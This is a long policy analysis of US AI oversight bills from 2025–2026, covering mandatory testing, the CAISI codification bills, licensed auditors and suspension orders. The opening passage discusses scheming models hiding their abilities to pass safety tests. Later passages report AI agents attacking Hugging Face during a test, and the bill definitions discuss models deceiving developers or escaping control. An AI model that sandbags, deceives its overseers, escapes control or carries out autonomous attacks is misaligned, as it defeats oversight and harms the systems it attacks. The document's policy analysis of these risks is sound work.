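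A scheming model may hide its abilities and so look safe in the tests meant to catch it. Access to the weights helps, because testers can retrain the model or examine its internal workings instead of relying on its answers. Even so, a clean result would show only that the testers had not found deception. The bill also calls for data on how likely an incident is in the outside world, which no set of laboratory tests can reliably estimate.

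The department also builds AI. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Genesis Mission, which combines the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI capabilities in a single system. That work gives the staff practical knowledge but also gives the department an interest in AI's success. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. This conflict of interest would be milder under S. 2938, since the department would mainly test and advise, but it would grow if Congress later gave the department licensing power.

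The other objection is secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with a competing bill, wanted Commerce to be responsible for AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than have the work buried in the national security apparatus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Secrecy is unavoidable for weapons tests wherever they take place, but little justifies it for work on labor markets and civil liberties, which a department that works in public would do better.

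The division suggests that the laboratories could do the classified tests for an office in Commerce, roughly as S. 4178 would have used them in its voluntary testbeds. The Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, likewise considers CAISI "a far more natural home", because CAISI already knows the developers and the laboratories and works alongside NIST's standards staff.

### Support, criticism and Blackburn's draft

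Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill after a year of debate in Congress over whether to do away with AI regulation. In the group's *Sen Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, he argued that if AI could come to exceed human intelligence, as its developers believed, Congress needed to get serious about federal oversight.

The bill gained a wider audience in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, one title adopted the Energy program, including its requirement to provide information and its bar on deployment, and another would authorize CAISI. The draft thus combined a voluntary office in Commerce with a compulsory program in Energy. It also required foreign AI developers to appoint a US agent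 to receive legal papers, which would have made it somewhat easier to pursue a foreign company than under S. 2938 alone.

The most detailed criticism of the Energy program came in response to Blackburn's draft. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, April 2026) objected that the program would duplicate CAISI's work and that the department would have to build it in 90 days without new money. Both objections also apply to S. 2938. Energy could start with the laboratories' current staff and computers, but it would have to take them from other work, and red teams as skilled as the best attackers are expensive.

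The think tank worried most about the weights of frontier models, which represent billions of dollars of research and can fit on a thumb drive. Foreign governments want them, and a second copy held by the US government would give thieves another target. The Energy Department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

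Supporters can answer that the department would ask only for what it needs, and that the bill would allow it to test a model on the developer's own computers. Companies' security fails too, as the think tank concedes. But S. 2938 has no rules for protecting what developers hand over and, unlike S. 5616, does not require the department to write any. This omission is serious because the Secretary of Energy could demand so much, and the sponsors could fix it without weakening the tests.

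The think tank also argued, less persuasively, that the creation of CAISI had settled the question of compulsory testing in favor of voluntary agreements. The executive branch created CAISI without a vote, and its choice cannot settle what Congress should require. Hawley and Blumenthal later argued in a September 2026 letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That does not fully answer the think tank, which was defending government tests carried out by agreement. A fuller answer would be that agreements fail when a developer with something to hide declines to sign.

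Chemical Facility Security News predicted that the program would certainly grow into active regulation. The required plan gives that prediction some support, since the department would have to recommend licensing requirements even if the tests found nothing alarming. Congress would still have to pass another law to adopt those requirements.

### From introduction to December 2026

Although S. 2938 gives the testing role to the Energy Department, the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the referral. It lists two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican who sits on the committee, a description that fits Blackburn. Blackburn's own version was still a discussion draft in late April 2026. The bills that draft drew on had generally not received markups, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online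 landscape* (2026).

Interest in the bill revived in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and staff at leading companies had warned publicly about their products. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and added, "I'd like to put a little more process around it". In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) had criticized the administration's voluntary review of new models for using opaque standards to judge national security risk. S. 2938 would make the tests standardized and compulsory, but it would not specify how much risk is acceptable.

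The request for a vote came as the House was about to leave for six weeks, and Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled no action on AI before then. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, also found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill.

Meanwhile, as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sent the company 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). The attack grew out of one of OpenAI's tests. A ban on deployment would not have prevented it, because the company had not released anything. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department might have examined the model beforehand, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to cancel the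 test.

The subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks on September 30. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, with evaluators embedded in the process. S. 2938 covers that period but does not provide for embedded evaluators. Blumenthal urged colleagues to support the bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Republicans Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Hawley spent much of the hearing on a separate, forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

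The subcommittee did not mark up S. 2938 at the hearing and had no power to send it to the floor. As of early December 2026, the bill was still with the Commerce Committee, with no recorded vote and no known House companion.

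## The 2026 bills to authorize the renamed center

Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26, 2026, as S. 3952. Like their 2024 bill, S. 4178, it would write the AI office at NIST into law and keep its dealings with companies voluntary. In June Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House bill, H.R. 9363, that would authorize money for the office and give it a clearer national security mission, but no power over developers. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

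### S. 3952 and its 2024 version

The senators based S. 3952 on the Senate Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), which Cantwell and Young had prepared for the July 2024 markup. The new bill keeps the 90-day deadline for establishing the office, the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, and the seven-year limit on the testbeds. As the substitute did, it raises the number of technical experts NIST can hire outside the normal process from 15 to 30. It still authorizes no specific sum for the office.

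The most visible difference between S. 3952 and the 2024 bill is the name of the office, which changes from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. The word "safety" does not appear in the section on the center. R Street Institute's *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government* had described the 2024 institute as a source of standards to ensure national security, public safety and individual rights. In 2026 the sponsors presented their bill mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI.

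Dropping the word "safety" changed little in practice, because in 2024 the committee had already cut the duties to research model safety and regularly evaluate capabilities, and the senators did not restore them.

The bill now before the Senate Commerce Committee lists 17 tasks for the center. The center would assess AI systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer, support red-teaming, and set up "blue teams", which look for weaknesses in a system and help its owner fix them. It would also catalog the tests that companies and universities already use and check whether those tests work. Other tasks have little to do with testing advanced models. For example, the center would list occupations that need AI training, study weak points in the chip supply chain, and find ways for the government to use AI against fraud. The bill does not rank these tasks, so a small office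 would have to set its own priorities.

National security is one of many subjects on this list. The center would examine safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. NIST would run the testbeds with the Energy Department and would have to give such dangers priority there. Officials would also have to consider tests for models that are trained mainly on biological sequences and could help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon.

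The senators adopted the administration's name for the office but not its whole mission. S. 3952 does not list assessing foreign AI systems, which has been one of CAISI's main jobs since June 2025. It does require tools for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had left out of the office's mission. The bill would make that work a legal requirement, so a secretary could no longer drop it by issuing a press statement.

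The new bill omits two amendments from the 2024 markup: Ted Cruz's ban on agencies promoting 13 ideas and Young's nonprofit foundation for NIST. It keeps Cruz's audits of outside fellows and Ted Budd's conditions on cooperation with China. It also bars any organization controlled or influenced by certain foreign governments, including China's, from using the center's resources.

The revision was incomplete. A clause on government datasets still refers to President Biden's AI order, which had been revoked more than a year earlier. S. 3952 also repeats the 2024 text's instruction for "the Director" to establish the office without specifying which director, a problem the Future of Life Institute had pointed out. A heading in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global*, still describes the bill as authorizing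 the "NIST AI Safety Institute". The announcement also promises standards for documenting AI systems, but the committee removed those in 2024 and they are not among the 17 tasks.

The testbed section has a more serious fault. The Energy Department's laboratories would help run the tests, including classified ones, but only the company and NIST could see material the company considered confidential. Read literally, a laboratory could test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons but could not see the confidential details of how the model works. The sponsors could fix this by adding the laboratories to those allowed access.

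The 2024 rule that NIST must reimburse the laboratories also remains, but "the Secretary" can waive it to serve the missions of the Commerce Department. "The Secretary" apparently means the Secretary of Commerce, who could then excuse NIST, an agency within that department, from paying.

Software associations, technology trade groups and organizations worried about AI's dangers endorsed the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said it "gets the federal role in AI policy exactly right" and called CAISI the government's core capacity for measuring and evaluating frontier systems. The second description fits the office's current work better than the bill, which assigns most of the testing to the testbeds. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards, asked Congress to follow the bill with legislation on AI's effects on workers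 and families.

According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, Cruz helped keep the 2024 version out of that year's defense act. He now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which is responsible for S. 3952. The new name might address one of his objections, but the bill still does not stop other agencies from turning NIST's voluntary standards into binding rules. The committee had not voted on the bill by April, when the last recorded action was an order for a star print, a corrected reprint. The bill was still in committee in early September, and no later vote is known.

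### Obernolte's Center for AI Security and Innovation

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, on June 18, 2026, with three other Republicans and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. One of the Republicans was Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, after adopting a replacement text from Obernolte.

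The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish the Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST and three months to appoint its director. The center would measure AI's risks to national and economic security. It would have to evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and compare the two sides' progress.

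Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The center would also work on protecting AI systems from tampering, data leaks, jailbreaks and "extraction", in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. It would help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, then find out whether companies were using them and what obstacles they faced.

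This is closer to what CAISI already does than S. 3952 is. It would also protect that work more firmly by legally requiring the director to evaluate advanced models. A developer could still refuse to provide a model, and the center would then have to test whatever version was available to the public.

The bill would give the center 180 days to publish a definition of which models count as advanced, based on capabilities with security implications. The center would write the definition in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and could update it without going back to Congress. S. 5616 and S. 2938 instead set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in their text. Obernolte could leave the definition more flexible because a developer that fell under it would face no new obligation.

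Obernolte's replacement text altered the center's duties, although the committee described it as making "conforming and technical changes". The June 16 House draft would have required the center to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices after consulting developers. The replacement dropped that requirement and let the director decide whether to publish evaluations. By November 2026 the existing center had stopped publishing its research, which the bill would not have forbidden. The bill would have required an annual report to two congressional committees on the center's budget, its goals, the state of foreign competition and any dangerous new capabilities the center expected.

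The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, which would give the center influence at the White House while keeping it at NIST. But the bill does not expressly stop an administration from lending the center's staff to the White House, so it might not have prevented the change in reporting lines that autumn.

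H.R. 9363 also protects companies' information differently from S. 3952. The center could share confidential material with other agencies, so the Defense Department could learn that a model was dangerous, which S. 3952 would make difficult. But no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the material to regulate the company's related activities, so a regulator that learned of the danger from the center would need to find evidence elsewhere before acting. Obernolte's 2024 bill, H.R. 9497, had a similar rule.

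Committee members added several subjects to the center's work. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, won support for voluntary standards on testing AI agents. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) describes these agents as systems that take "self-directed actions" toward a user's goal. Less than a month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Such standards might have helped OpenAI plan that test more safely, but the bill would not have required the company to follow them.

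George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added autonomous AI research and development to the risks the center would evaluate, where practicable. His amendment in the House Science Committee would also have the center track how well AI contributes to scientific breakthroughs. Foushee added work on explaining how models reach their results. She withdrew a separate proposal to assess how safe AI is for children.

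The new name replaces "Standards" in the current name with "Security". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, instead wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at", according to MeriTalk. A third codification bill, H.R. 8516, would keep the CAISI name but include safety in the office's purpose, alongside security and reliability, according to Bill Sponsor. By October the administration had adopted another name, CAISSI, so any of the three bills would probably have renamed the office again.

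| | S. 3952 as introduced | H.R. 9363 as approved in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Deadline to establish it | 90 days | 60 days |
| Main purpose | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Measuring and reducing security risks |
| Evaluating foreign adversaries' models | Not listed | Required |
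| Testbeds with the Energy Department | Yes, for seven years | No |
| Company information | Only the company and the center may see confidential material | Other agencies may see it but may not use it to regulate the company |
| Money authorized for the center | None specified | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Technical experts hired outside the normal process | 30 for all of NIST | 15 for the center |
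| Expiry of the center | None | Five years after enactment |

### What $20 million would buy

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. The bill would authorize a full year of funding for 2032, although the center would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the center's legal authority would end in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032.

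Obernolte thought $20 million was "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment at the markup to authorize $100 million a year. Roll Call reported that he then withdrew it, saying the sponsors could not yet know exactly how much the center needed but would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin also favored a higher figure and promised to work on it, but did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill". He may have feared losing Republican votes over the cost, which had already been an issue at the 2024 markup.

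If an average employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office expenses, and the center spends half its budget on staff and half on computing, contractors and equipment, it could employ 20 people on $10 million, 40 on $20 million and 200 on $100 million. It could employ fewer if it had to raise pay to compete with AI companies or spend more on tests. Evaluating an agent can require running it many times on long tasks, so computing costs could rise quickly as models improve.

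In the Senate Commerce Committee's February announcement, Paul Lekas of the software association SIIA said that the UK AI Security Institute had ten times NIST's staff and funding for this work. Applied to the $10 million appropriation, that ratio implies a British budget of about $100 million, the same amount as in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. A $20 million appropriation would still give the American center only a fifth of the estimated British budget.

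H.R. 9363 would let the center hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. If all 15 received the maximum, their basic pay would total about $4.5 million, less than a quarter of the authorized budget. Even with more money, the center would have to hire its other specialists through the ordinary system.

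Obernolte also proposed removing the cap of 15, then withdrew that amendment because the right number was unclear. The cap's wording needs attention in any case, because the bill applies it to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also authorizes the center's ordinary employees. A strict reading could therefore limit the whole center to 15 people. The sponsors evidently meant to cap only technical experts, and replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would make that clear.

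S. 3952 would instead help by raising the number of such experts across all of NIST to 30. The center would have to compete for them with the agency's other laboratories, and the bill authorizes no money to pay them. It directs the testbed program to use existing tools where practicable and to look for ways to run tests with less computing power. Those measures could let a small budget cover more testing, but the center would still need experts to design the tests and judge the results.

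### The search for a must-pass bill in 2026

H.R. 9363 did not reach the House floor quickly after the unanimous committee vote. In early August, Modern Action and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* still listed the June 25 vote as the latest action. The House then left Washington early in September and was not due back until after the midterm elections, according to McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went*. That left little time for the bill to pass both chambers and made attaching it to other legislation more attractive.

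The annual defense bill was again the obvious one to attach them to. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version, H.R. 8800, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Neither codification bill is known to have been attached to either version.

Adding one on the House floor would have required the leadership's cooperation, because the House Rules Committee set a "structured rule" for H.R. 8800, which let members offer only amendments the committee had approved in advance. Proposals about AI and computing had a better chance if they served the military. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a floor amendment for a military trial of data centers in orbit.

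*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, submitted by Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, would have the Defense Department build and test highly secure AI data centers in consultation with the head of CAISI. The amendment would draw on the center's expertise but would not establish it in law, fund it or protect it from closure.

The sponsors could still ask House and Senate negotiators to add a codification bill to the final defense text, or try to include one in a year-end spending package. The House had already prepared to debate a continuing appropriations bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 9770. Such a bill normally keeps programs near the previous year's funding, so without a special increase the center would remain at about $10 million even if Congress attached H.R. 9363 to the bill.

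S. 3952 might also become law as part of a larger package. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists it among the bipartisan bills incorporated into that June draft, which combined codifying the center with preempting state AI laws. Joining the package could win the center more supporters, but it would also tie the center's authorization to preemption, a much more divisive issue. As of early December 2026, neither S. 3952 nor H.R. 9363 was known to have been added to a must-pass bill.

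## The FRONTIER Act of 2026 and its licensed auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed that the largest AI developers hire government-licensed private auditors. The idea first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft the two released on June 4, 2026. On July 23 they introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Developers would still decide when to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

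### The Great American AI Act

The sponsors published 269 pages of legislative text for comment by companies, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had four titles, which covered frontier models, AI fraud and free speech; education and jobs; cybersecurity; and research and international cooperation. The research title included testbeds, prize competitions and the audits of outside fellows that Ted Cruz had added to the Senate's codification bill in 2024.

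The draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and the Commerce Department 60 days to establish it. Most of the center's duties resembled those in the codification bills, such as evaluating American and foreign systems and writing voluntary guidance. But the center would also have licensed the auditors and analyzed their reports, so the same office would have worked with developers voluntarily and helped run a compulsory scheme. S. 5616 and S. 2938 had kept those roles separate.

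The bill would have given CAISI more money for this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the draft authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029 and let the center pay technical experts above the normal government pay scale. Later in June, Obernolte sought the same annual amount for the center in the amendment to H.R. 9363 that he withdrew.

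The draft would have covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. Those with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a licensed auditor, which the draft called an "independent verification organization". ArcaMax reported that the auditors would have checked each developer twice a year and that violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Lawmakers wrote in a summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that auditors would need "sufficient access to company materials".

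The act's requirement for outside audits built on a similar one in SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the federal version as a dramatic expansion because it added licensing, more frequent audits and a liability shield for auditors.

In return for these duties, developers would have gained a three-year federal preemption of state AI regulation, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The preemption covered laws on how companies develop models, but states could still have regulated how people and businesses use them. DLA Piper thought the preemption could displace three states' laws on frontier developers.

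The law firm Hooper Lundy reported that House Democrats objected mainly to the draft's preemption, and their commission on AI did not support it, while House Republicans worried about innovation. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft FRONTIER Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Even an opponent of the draft as written therefore supported the audits, which gave the sponsors a reason to keep them and narrow the preemption.

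### Why the frontier rules became a separate bill

The sponsors are not known to have explained the split, but a narrower bill was likely to face fewer committees. H.R. 9925, the narrower bill, went to two in the House: Energy and Commerce, and Science. The full draft also dealt with schools, layoffs and financial crime, so it would probably have gone to several more, any of which could have delayed it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute post, guesses that the sponsors had included the other titles to win support.

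H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to codify the center, covered a large part of the draft and had already cleared the House Science Committee in June. The July attack on Hugging Face then made rules for frontier models more urgent than proposals such as an AI workforce research hub.

The sponsors changed the frontier rules as well as separating them.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
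| Money authorized for the office | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Federal orders to suspend a model | No | Yes |
| State laws displaced | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, with no expiry |
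| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

The new bill was tougher on dangerous models and easier on middle-sized developers. It also left a much weaker office to enforce the rules.

### The three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts any later training by the developer toward it. Every developer above the threshold would have some duties, and those with more revenue and spending would have more. The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

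| Tier | Additional test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A public risk-management framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular reports on internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

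*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier would contain about five companies. It also praises the bill for closing a gap in the June draft, which would have let a rich start-up with no products train frontier models without any duties. The bill closes only part of that gap, because a developer must meet both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A company that had spent $30 billion on AI but earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which requires neither a framework nor an auditor.

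The under secretary could raise the computing and financial thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This restriction is hard to reconcile with an instruction to consider advances in efficiency, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

### Model reports, frameworks and incidents

Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* uses the industry's term "model cards" for what the bill calls transparency reports. A developer would have to publish one by the day it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk, including their results and how far outsiders took part. Developers could redact trade secrets and security information from the public version but would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy.

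Reports from developers in the lowest tier might contain little about danger, because the bill calls for assessments made under a developer's risk framework but requires only large and very large developers to have such a framework.

Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide that a model is too risky to release or use internally, protect its weights, and respond to incidents. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements, and the first frameworks would be due after a year. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the frameworks as conforming to those requirements. The clause that obliges developers to publish and follow frameworks does not mention the minimum requirements, but a court would probably read the two provisions together.

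"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
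- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition is broader than the list of risks in S. 5616, which left out loss of control. It would still exclude a model that caused thousands of small frauds, because no single incident would be large enough.

Even if no disaster had occurred, developers would have 72 hours to report stolen weights, a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Members of the public could also submit confidential reports.

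*Congress moves at tech pace* reads "loss of control" as covering any model's escape from its test environment, but the bill does not define the phrase, so a company whose model escaped could argue that it had regained control or never fully lost it. The Canary Institute wanted the sponsors to add a definition that clearly covers such escapes.

A developer that failed to meet these duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted into the scheme, would have to sue to collect the penalty and could also ask the court to order the developer to comply.

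Large developers would also have to register, disclose their owners and pay a fee before lawfully developing or operating a frontier model. This requirement resembles a license, except that the bill gives the under secretary no express power to reject a registration. An unregistered company would pay $10,000 a day, a small sum for a firm that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

### Two kinds of audit

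The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly outside audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside auditor to assess whether the framework and the company's conduct kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The licensed auditor's work matters more, because a company with a weak framework could pass the yearly audit by following it.

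The yearly auditor would need proven competence and experience with specialists in frontier safety, but not a license. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would pay for the audit but could not make the payment depend on the result.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant and revoke the other auditors' licenses. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote. To approve an applicant, the under secretary would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that its plan would ensure acceptable mitigation of risk. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on these decisions.

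The under secretary would write minimum requirements for the assessments, and each applicant for a license would propose its own tests and methods, so two auditors could use different methods under the same rules. Auditors could then improve their tests without waiting for the government, but a developer could also look for the auditor whose methods suited it best. The under secretary would have to set the minimum high enough to make that pointless.

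The bill sets the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $2 billion, so a developer that predicts $20 billion in benefits could argue that the model passes easily. Another assessor might give extra weight to a disaster that society could not recover from. The bill does not specify whether to add that weight, how to value lives, or whether the company's profits count as benefits, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same evidence.

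The bill requires the developer to "retain" a licensed auditor, which implies that the developer would choose and pay the firm. But it does not mention fees, and its ban on payments that depend on results applies only to the yearly audit. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing the auditors' funding, and could extend the ban to licensed auditors. Putting that extension in the bill would be safer.

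Even with a fixed fee, an auditor would have a strong reason not to offend any client, because losing one of about five possible clients would cut its market by a fifth. H.R. 9925 would still let developers choose their evaluator, but only from licensed firms.

The threat of losing a license would, however, give auditors a reason to report problems early. The under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the auditors were and whether there were enough of them.

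Licensed auditors would be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person, or the family of someone killed, would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that carelessly missed a danger could lose its license but would not owe damages. The immunity would not extend to developers. The argument for it is that one large judgment could bankrupt any auditing firm, so few firms might enter the business without it. But the immunity would also remove a strong reason to be careful in a market where clients already have too much influence.

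### What happens after a bad finding

A licensed auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result.

If, for example, an auditor reports on June 1 that a company's safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate and recommends stronger ones, the company has until June 15 to tell the auditor what it has done or intends to do. The auditor then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By July 1 the company must send the under secretary its own account, including the auditor's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report with a summary.

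The company could still refuse to make the changes. The bill penalizes a failure to respond, publish or give access, but it does not expressly require the company to carry out a recommendation. The under secretary's rules would have to address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow a binding order. However, the bill's fines apply to listed duties and do not clearly cover violations of such a rule. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding an express duty to comply.

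The company could also release the model on June 2. The bill would not require an audit before each release, and a bad report would not block a release. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model, but the bill would not require the developer to wait for the result.

A company's own framework might restrain it more. If the framework prohibited releasing a model with inadequate biological safeguards, releasing one would violate the company's duty to follow the framework, and the Attorney General could seek fines and a court order. But the company could first weaken the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. It would also have a reason to avoid firm commitments, unless the under secretary's minimum requirements included them.

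An auditor that discovered an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

### Orders to suspend a model

H.R. 9925 would let the secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model if the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, though the bill does not include premarket review. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or safeguards, and it could come before or after release.

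In 2024, S. 5616 proposed bans on deployment and prison terms of up to ten years. *Congress moves at tech pace* nevertheless calls H.R. 9925 the first introduced federal bill under which someone could turn off a frontier model, and the first to propose criminal penalties for frontier AI. H.R. 9925 would go further than S. 5616 by covering training, internal use and models already on the market, so it could have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

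The secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, the secretary could issue the order first. The developer would have 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire after 45 days, which would leave the secretary at least five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

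At the hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence for its order, but the secretary would be judging his or her own decision. A court could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims, so a developer could lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the danger was real. Supporters can answer that pausing an order by mistake might allow a catastrophe, which would be worse than the money lost to a mistaken order. That argument is persuasive for a model that could spread a pathogen, but less so if the secretary uses the power loosely.

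The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read literally, this definition requires the chance to exist now but doesn't require the disaster to be near. A secretary might use that reading to suspend any model that poses a serious long-term danger, though a court might reject it because it would make "imminent" almost meaningless.

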